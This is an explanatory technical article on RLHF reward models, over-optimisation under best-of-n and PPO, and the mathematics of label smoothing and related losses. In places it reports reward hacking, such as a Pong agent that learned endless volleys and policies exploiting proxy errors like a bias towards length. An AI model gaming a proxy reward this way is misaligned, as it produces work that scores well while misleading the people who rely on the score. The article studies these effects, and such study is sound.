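# Label smoothing in reward models and over-optimisation by best-of-n sampling and PPO

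## Reward models, best-of-n, PPO and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use the score to improve a language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Over-optimisation means optimising the score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

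Reward models also tend to be overconfident, giving near-certain predictions about pairs on which people would disagree. A common remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the training targets of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one with 1 − ε and ε, for some small ε. One might hope that a less confident reward model will also be harder to exploit.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

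Reward models are trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response a person chose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a pair's label depends partly on who ranked the responses.

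Developers turn such pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The score gap, Δ, is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Under the model, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the logistic function of the gap. If one response scores 2.5 and another 1.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would prefer the first. With a gap of 0 the predicted split is even, and with a gap of 4 about 98% would prefer the higher-scoring response.

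Training minimises the average of −log σ(Δ) over the pairs. This loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction. Widening a gap in the right direction always lowers the loss a little further, and no finite gap brings it to zero.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. This allowed the InstructGPT team to shift the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 2.5 on its own therefore doesn't represent a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point in arguing against reading rewards as confidence.

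### Two ways to optimise against the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. A larger n means stronger optimisation, which researchers usually measure by the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the starting model's distribution. This is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after selection to its probability before.

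For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let u be the share of the starting model's output that scores below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), and averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 at n = 1, where there is no selection, 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.01 nats at n = 405. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL, and reaching ten nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

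Many papers state this formula as an equality, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is usual for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

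PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does change the language model. It is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its characteristic device: once an update has moved the probability of an action outside a narrow band around its previous value, the objective offers no reward for moving it further. That limits each step, but many small steps can still carry the model a long way from its starting point. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the proxy score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x:

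R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_start is the starting model, and β is the KL coefficient. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the KL divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

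Best-of-n and PPO increase KL divergence from the initial policy at very different rates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached 8.4 nats with best-of-12,500, while some of their PPO runs exceeded 150. The same KL represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, so comparing them at equal KL is misleading.

### The gold-model experiment

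Early experiments with human judges already showed over-optimisation. The summarisation team trained several models with PPO at different values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but past a certain point their quality fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Studying this effect systematically would take too many human judgements to be practical.

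Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a second reward model in place of people. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work, defined what counted as a good response. A language model generated pairs of responses, and the gold model always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, so the labels had no noise. The team held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the language model's answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold score, which neither method had access to.

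The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. (The original has α and β, but β already denotes the KL coefficient.) The constant a describes the early gains and b the force that bends the curve down. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. It cannot hold close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

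The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell. More data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect on the gold score, while four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially. The KL penalty, which was switched off for most runs, acted like early stopping in this setting.

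These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also makes mistakes. It provides a fixed standard that researchers can query as often as they like, but the method cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or differences between its labels and what people want.

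Gao and colleagues mostly use responses unlike the training data to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point at which length helps. They also consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. This noise makes selection less effective, but if the gold scores are also normally distributed, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, so the noise alone would not explain the decline.

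Later work has repeated the set-up under other conditions. Coste and colleagues used openly available models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, and still found over-optimisation with single reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) collected new gold labels on the optimised model's outputs and retrained the proxy over several rounds. It reports that over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and that improvements levelled off after three rounds.

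What Gao and colleagues could not pin down was how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a rule in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument treats gold scores as draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so they can support a gain of at most order √log M, whatever the training method. Up to that limit, the gain grows as √K, as in the older law. Beyond it, more KL adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow as log M. With ten times the data, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, which for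 best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root fits only slightly better for that proxy; without label noise, its advantage is clearer for the larger ones. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when the team drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. Instead of training with PPO, Aouad and colleagues used an idealised substitute that reweights sampled responses by their proxy scores.

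### Overfitting, overconfidence and over-optimisation

Three faults are easy to confuse, partly because the terms have been used loosely. For example, the summarisation paper's caption for its falling curve says that optimisation "eventually overfits".

Overfitting means that the reward model does worse on new pairs from the same source than on the pairs it trained on. Held-out pairs are enough to detect it. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all their pairs together, each response appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update solved the problem.

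A reward model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities are too extreme. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls a reward model calibrated if, among all pairs where it gives one response probability p of being preferred, people prefer that response a fraction p of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and these fractions. A reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. For example, multiplying every score by five doesn't change which response wins in any pair, but it turns a prediction of 73% into 99.3%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models trained on noisier labels had a lower calibration error. Random label errors contain no information about quality, so a reward model can evidently become better calibrated without becoming more accurate. Across reward models on a public benchmark, *Calibrated Preference Learning*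 (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. It left the effect of calibration on fine-tuned language models to future work.

Over-optimisation happens after the reward model is trained, when best-of-n or PPO searches for responses that score highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and a harder search finds more of the second kind. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where the training and test figures measure the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the language model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right target. Held-out pairs give poor warning of this because they come from the old distribution of responses, and the search moves away from that distribution.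 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in predictive quality the reward-model generalisation gap.

Still, one bad label can cause all three faults at once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favours the third response. No other comparison contradicts it, so minimising the loss pushes the third response's score above the first's without limit. The reward model then gives the wrong preference a probability close to 1, its loss on new pairs is enormous, and any optimiser that relies on it will choose a worthless response. In this case, limiting the reward model's confidence addresses the cause of the problem.

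The summarisation team's larger reward model had a bias towards length that no stray label explains and that would be there at any level of confidence. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The evidence on whether held-out performance predicts resistance to optimisation is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that proxies with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, while *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model optimised against it.

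Label smoothing changes the training targets, so it could plausibly reduce overfitting and overconfidence. The question is whether reducing them also reduces over-optimisation.

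## The label-smoothing loss and its effect on score gaps

### Origins in image classification

Label smoothing began in image classification, where a network gives every label a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, no finite logits minimise the training loss, just as no finite score gap minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) thought that a network trained on these targets may overfit, because it learns to give its training labels full probability, and will adapt slowly, because the differences between its logits become very large.

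Label smoothing takes a share ε of the target away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K labels. On average, this has the same effect as replacing the correct label with a randomly drawn one with probability ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports a larger effect on calibration. Smoothing cut the expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet, and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-to-German translation. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant after training and so leaves their order unchanged, gave lower errors than smoothing in all three cases (0.021, 0.022 and 0.018).

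Smoothing can also harm distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had a test error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. When smoothing replaced another regulariser, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but its student's rose to 0.91%. Müller and colleagues attribute this to information lost from the teacher's logits. Without smoothing, the logits show how much an image resembles each of the wrong categories, and the student learns from these resemblances. Smoothing pushes the difference between the correct logit and every incorrect one towards the same constant, which erases much of that information. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) also reported this loss but found that distillation usually worked anyway, except when there were very many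 categories or the examples were spread very unevenly across them.

Label smoothing can make a reward model lose information about the size of the gap between two responses, meaning how much better one is than the other. There is no information about resemblance to a third label to lose, because the model compares only two responses.

### The smoothed loss for preference pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the smoothed loss for reward models, with the targets 1 − ε and ε:

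L(Δ) = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

A simpler form follows from a property of the logistic function:

σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ) = e^−Δ/(1 + e^−Δ) = e^−Δ · σ(Δ).

Taking logarithms gives log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this into the loss,

L(Δ) = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(Δ) + εΔ = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

The smoothed loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss plus εΔ, where Δ is the score gap. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) give this identity in *GRAM* for a generative reward model, where Δ is the difference between the logits of the answer tokens A and B. It also holds when Δ is the difference between two separately computed scores.

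Label smoothing adds a term to the loss that is proportional to the score gap. This term raises the loss when the reward model confidently ranks a pair correctly, and lowers it slightly when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round. At ε = 0.1 and a gap of −2, for example, smoothing lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.93.

Training follows the gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) is σ(Δ) − 1, and the extra term adds ε, so

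dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − (1 − ε).

A negative gradient means that training widens the gap, and a positive one means that training narrows it. For ε = 0.1 the figures are:

| Gap Δ | Plain loss | Smoothed loss | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.93 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
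| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | −0.0003 | +0.10 |

The two gradients differ by exactly ε in every row. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The difference matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, where the plain gradient is small. Smoothing restrains wide gaps fairly weakly. However wide a gap becomes, the gradient narrowing it never exceeds ε in size, while a badly misranked pair produces a gradient of nearly 1 − ε in the other direction. With ε = 0.01, the ratio between these limits is 99 to 1.

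The loss is lowest where the gradient is zero, at σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5 it is zero and the labels teach nothing.

This formula is the same for every pair of responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the plain loss and averaged their score gaps for each pair. When a user asked for a singer's home address, refusing scored 9.16 higher than supplying it. When a user asked for help with a running routine, the two responses were nearly identical questions, and the gap was 0.0027. At ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 for both pairs, even though the preference is obvious in the first and marginal in the second. A network may be unable to tell the two questions apart well enough to reach that gap.

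At the score gap that minimises it, the smoothed loss is still 0.06 for ε = 0.01 and 0.33 for ε = 0.1, so a higher training loss after smoothing doesn't by itself mean the reward model is worse. On the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences, Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw the ordinary training loss fall quickly to zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero.

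Papers define ε in two ways, so the same value can mean different amounts of smoothing. In the formulas above, as in *GRAM*, all of ε moves to the opposite label. Szegedy and colleagues spread it evenly over all the labels, including the correct one, so with two labels the correct one gets half of it back and its target is 1 − ε/2. A smoothing weight of 0.1 under their convention therefore equals 0.05 here, and the score gap that minimises the loss is 2.94, compared with 2.20 for ε = 0.1 in the formulas above.

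### Gaps without limit under the plain loss

The plain loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Suppose the training pairs are separable, meaning that some setting of the reward model's weights ranks every pair correctly. The last layer of a standard reward model is linear, so doubling its weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, and each further doubling lowers it again. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the weights of a linear classifier grow for as long as training continues in this setting, while their direction settles on the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Under the smoothed loss the growth has to stop, because widening a gap beyond a certain point raises the loss.

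Statisticians met this problem long before language models, when ranking players from game results. If one player beats another five times out of five, the most likely winning probability is 1 and the estimated difference in ability is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes Ford's general condition for finite estimates, from 1957, which is that however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. One remedy in that paper is to add a fraction of a drawn game to each pair's record. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds ε wins in each direction to every pair that has played, and proves that this gives unique, finite scores as long as the games connect all the players.

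Label smoothing resembles these invented games, but its score gap doesn't grow as unanimous comparisons accumulate, so it is a poor substitute for a measure of how much evidence there is. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one response has won every comparison with another. After one comparison, the invented wins produce a gap of log(1.1/0.1) = 2.40, and smoothing produces 2.20. After 1,000 comparisons, the invented wins hardly matter and the gap is 9.21, but under smoothing it is still 2.20.

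In the example from *Iterative Data Smoothing*, a single unlucky comparison gave a worthless response an infinitely higher score than a good one. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the gap to 2.20 points, but the worthless response still scores higher, so best-of-n will select it whenever it appears among the n draws.

For PPO the limit can matter more. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that an infinite gap disables the KL penalty. The language model that best balances reward against the penalty gives a response y a probability proportional to

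π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

A score gap of Δ multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the better response over the worse one by e^(Δ/β). If Δ is infinite, the worse response has probability zero whatever β is. The gap can be infinite even when people are divided. If 80% of people prefer one response, three judgements in the data will all favour it about half the time.

Smoothing replaces the infinite factor with ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β), so how much the limit helps depends heavily on the KL coefficient β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the odds change by a factor of only 9. With β = 0.1, the factor is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, and the worse response still practically disappears.

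The effect of smoothing also depends on how large the gaps would have become without it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when the best scores are infinite, real reward models underfit because training and regularisation keep their scores finite. They consider this underfitting essential for keeping the language model close to its starting point. A reward model that stops training with gaps of about 2 would gain little protection from ε = 0.01, because the loss is then lowest at a gap of 4.60.

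### Pairs on which people disagree

So far each pair had a single recorded verdict, or a unanimous one. Now let a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. When the record favours A, the gradient is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). When it favours B, the target for A is ε and the gradient is σ(Δ) − ε. Over many records the average gradient is zero when

σ(Δ) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

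With plenty of data, a reward model trained on the plain loss would predict the true probability p. One trained on the smoothed loss would predict a value closer to one half, with the distance from one half multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Smoothing can bring predictions closer to the truth if overfitting has made the plain model overconfident, but it makes an already calibrated model underconfident.

Chowdhury and colleagues use the same formula for a different situation, in which each recorded preference has a probability ε of being reversed. On average, smoothing clean labels is equivalent to reversing a fraction ε of them at random. Smoothing doesn't correct existing errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the developer also smooths with ε = 0.1, the predicted preference probability's distance from one half is multiplied by 0.8 twice, which reduces it to 64% of its true value.

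The effect on score gaps is less even than the effect on probabilities. Here the true gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the gap that predicts p exactly:

| True gap | Share preferring A | Fitted gap, ε = 0.01 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.490 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.977 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.929 | 1.416 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.561 | 2.047 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4.562 | 2.194 |

At ε = 0.1, the fitted gap is 79% of a true gap of 0.5, 51% of a true gap of 4 and only 27% of a true gap of 8. Doubling the true gap from 4 to 8 adds just 0.15 to the fitted one. Small gaps shrink by nearly the same proportion, as if all the scores had been divided by 1.25, but large ones level off just below 2.20. Besides rescaling the rewards, smoothing therefore removes most of the difference between a clear preference and an overwhelming one.

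### Three responses and one score each

Because the shrinkage is uneven, the fitted gaps conflict once the data compare more than two responses to a prompt. For example, if A's true reward is 1 point above B's and B's is 1 point above C's, then A's is 2 points above C's. At ε = 0.1 the table gives fitted gaps of 0.776 for A over B, 0.776 for B over C and 1.416 for A over C. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot match all three, because matching the first two puts A 1.552 points above C.

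*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition for scores to reproduce a set of preference rates. It must be possible to assign each response a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. In the example, the odds before smoothing are e, e and e², which meet the condition because e times e is e². After smoothing they are 2.17, 2.17 and 4.12, which don't meet it because 2.17 squared is 4.72. So even if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the smoothed targets generally don't.

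Pukdee and colleagues also prove that, in such a case, training with the Bradley–Terry loss selects the scores whose predicted preference rates have the smallest average KL divergence from the actual rates, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. With smoothed labels, the same result applies to the smoothed rates. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit has score gaps of 0.736, 0.736 and 1.472. The reward model then predicts that 67.6% of people prefer A to B, against a target of 68.5%, and that 81.3% prefer A to C, against a target of 80.5%. The order is correct and the predictions are within one percentage point of their targets, so the contradiction hardly matters in this example.

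The mismatch between the model's predictions and the smoothed targets is larger when the labels are unanimous, as they were in the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, where the higher-scoring response always won. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the smoothed target is 90% for each of the three pairs. The best fit predicts 83.7% for A over B and for B over C, and 96.3% for A over C. Because the score gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, the fit restores part of the difference in gap size that smoothing would have erased.

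A generative reward model avoids this conflict if it reads both responses together and scores each pair separately. Its three logit differences don't have to add up, so it could in principle match 0.776, 0.776 and 1.416 exactly. Both kinds of reward model use the same loss, but the best attainable fit can differ.

Score gaps also add up along chains of comparisons. Suppose A always beats B and B always beats C, but A and C are never compared in the data. At ε = 0.1, each recorded pair can have the gap that minimises its loss, 2.20, which puts A 4.39 points above C and implies a preference of 98.8%. Longer chains can produce wider gaps. The limit of log((1 − ε)/ε) therefore applies to pairs in the training data, not to the full range of scores. Best-of-n and PPO can select responses that appear in no training pair, and the scores of those responses have no such limit.

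## Other ways to allow for doubtful preference labels

Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as equally doubtful by changing the training target. Other methods include the doubt in the predicted probability, or vary the target from pair to pair. Margin losses have a similar mathematical form but encourage wider score gaps. The methods differ most on pairs with a wrong label, where a good reward model has a negative score gap Δ, and on pairs that the model already separates widely and correctly.

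### A built-in error rate

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. Their reward model assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A random answer picks the better clip half the time, so the assumed rate of wrong answers is 5%. With ε = 0.05, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is

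P = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε,

and the loss is −log P. The justification is that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a label that contradicts a gap of 8 has a probability of 0.0003. Here it has a probability of 0.05, so the reward model can treat it as an ordinary slip.

The gradient is

dL/dΔ = −(1 − 2ε) σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) / P.

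The gradient is strongest, at −0.63, when the gap is about −1.5, and weakens as the gap becomes more negative, to −0.24 at −4 and −0.006 at −8. Smoothing with the same ε gives −0.93 and −0.95 at those two gaps, so a wrong label still affects training at nearly full strength. But the weaker gradient also means the reward model gets very little correction when it is badly wrong and the label is right.

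For pairs that the model already ranks correctly, the error rate barely changes the gradient. At a gap of 4, the gradient is −0.017, compared with −0.018 for the plain loss. It is negative at every gap, so minimising the loss always widens the gap. Smoothing with ε = 0.05 instead narrows any gap above 2.94.

Label smoothing and the error-rate model move the scores in opposite directions when people disagree. Suppose a pair of responses has many preference records, and 80% of them favour response A. The plain loss gives A a lead of 1.39, and smoothing reduces this to 1.21. The error-rate model treats some of the dissenting records as mistakes, so it solves 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05 = 0.80 and gives a lead of 1.61. If more than 95% of the records favour A, no finite lead is large enough. The error-rate model recovers the true preference rate if 5% of the labels really are wrong, but it doesn't limit the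 reward model's confidence.

There is little evidence for the 10% figure. Christiano and colleagues say that their modifications helped in early experiments, but none of their six ablations removes this one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they don't explain the choice of 0.1, and fits the constant to the data instead.

One of the ablations does show reward hacking. When the team collected all its labels at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless volleys. Those labels came from the game's true score, so they contained no human mistakes for the error rate to account for. The problem was that the reward model had been trained on too little of the behaviour that the agent later discovered.

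*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests the same idea under the name F-correction. The researchers flipped some labels in three datasets, then compared the reward models' predictions with the original labels. The correction raised the share of variation explained from 8.7% to 11.6% on HelpSteer, from 39.5% to 40.9% on UltraFeedback and from 64.2% to 66.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These gains are modest, and they may not carry over to pairs of responses because the labels rated single responses.

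### Margins and weights

A margin loss subtracts a required lead m from the score gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m), with gradient σ(Δ − m) − 1.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight chat models, sets the margin m according to whether the annotator rated the preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". One version uses margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these ratings, and another uses 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. With m = 3, a pair that already has a gap of 4 gets a gradient of −0.27, about 15 times what it would be without a margin. If the label is wrong, this larger gradient pushes the reward model further in the wrong direction.

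The "unsure" pairs have a margin of zero, so they are trained with the plain loss, which keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. These labels are close to random. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set but on only 54.7% of the "unsure" ones. A margin can mark a preference as strong but not as doubtful.

*Llama 2* reports better accuracy with the margin, especially on clearly different responses. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) took its margins from GPT-4's ratings and gained 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points on two test sets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Lambert observes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

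An alternative is to multiply the loss by the rating m, giving −m log σ(Δ). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the example of a pair with the top rating of 3 and a reward gap Δ of 3, where the margin loss is 0.69 and the scaled loss is 0.15. The paper warns that such a high margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. It also expects scaling to handle annotation errors better, since these are most common among slight preferences, which get the least weight. However, a wrong label on a pair with the top rating gets three times the weight it has in the unscaled loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

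### Soft labels from measured preference strength

A soft label replaces the fixed target 1 − ε with a target q that belongs to the pair:

L = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ), with gradient σ(Δ) − q.

The loss is lowest at a gap of log(q/(1 − q)), so each pair has its own optimal gap. But q is hard to estimate when the data contain only one label per pair.

One estimate is µ̂, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged across ten reward models. Wang and colleagues trained these models for *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, each on the same data in a different order. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, µ̂ was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, although the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice, and µ̂ was −5.86.

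To check the measure, the team sorted validation pairs by µ̂ and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest µ̂, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the lowest 500. The team then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on validation pairs, and those trained on the next two did no better than chance. When the team flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on normal data, so most of those labels were evidently wrong in a consistent way and still informative.

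*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, turns the measure into a soft label by setting q = σ(µ̂). The preferred gap is then µ̂. For the singer's home address, where µ̂ was 9.16, the target is 99.99%. For the two nearly identical questions about running it is 50.07%, and for the study advice it is 0.3%, which reverses the annotator's verdict. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.05 would set all three targets to 95%. This method is a form of distillation, with the ten models as the teacher. If all ten share an error, such as a bias towards long answers, it carries through their average into the soft label.

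The group trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against the resulting reward models and had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers with those of a model trained against a plain reward model. Each cell gives wins and losses over 100 prompts, and the rest were ties:

| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of µ̂ | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
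| Lowest labels flipped | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels, q = σ(µ̂) | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Soft labels won clearly on harmlessness and on both kinds of summary. The helpfulness result, 24 to 16, could easily be chance. On harmlessness, flipping the suspect labels without softening any did nearly as well, so most of that gain probably comes from correcting wrong labels. On the Reddit summaries, where the data were cleaner, the margin alone did as well as soft labels. Soft labels beat all the alternatives only on the news summaries, a kind of text absent from the training data.

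On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, soft labels raised the score from 5.82 to 6.32. On the harder Arena-Hard, the answers obtained with soft labels won 55.3% of comparisons with the plain baseline, but they were 14% longer on average, which may have influenced the judge in their favour.

The dialogue results in *Secrets of RLHF Part II* are identical to these, so the two papers count as one experiment, but they describe its best method differently. In the earlier paper, the method smooths labels only for pairs with a negative µ̂ and adds a margin to every pair. The margin formula printed in both papers puts µ̂ outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the code.

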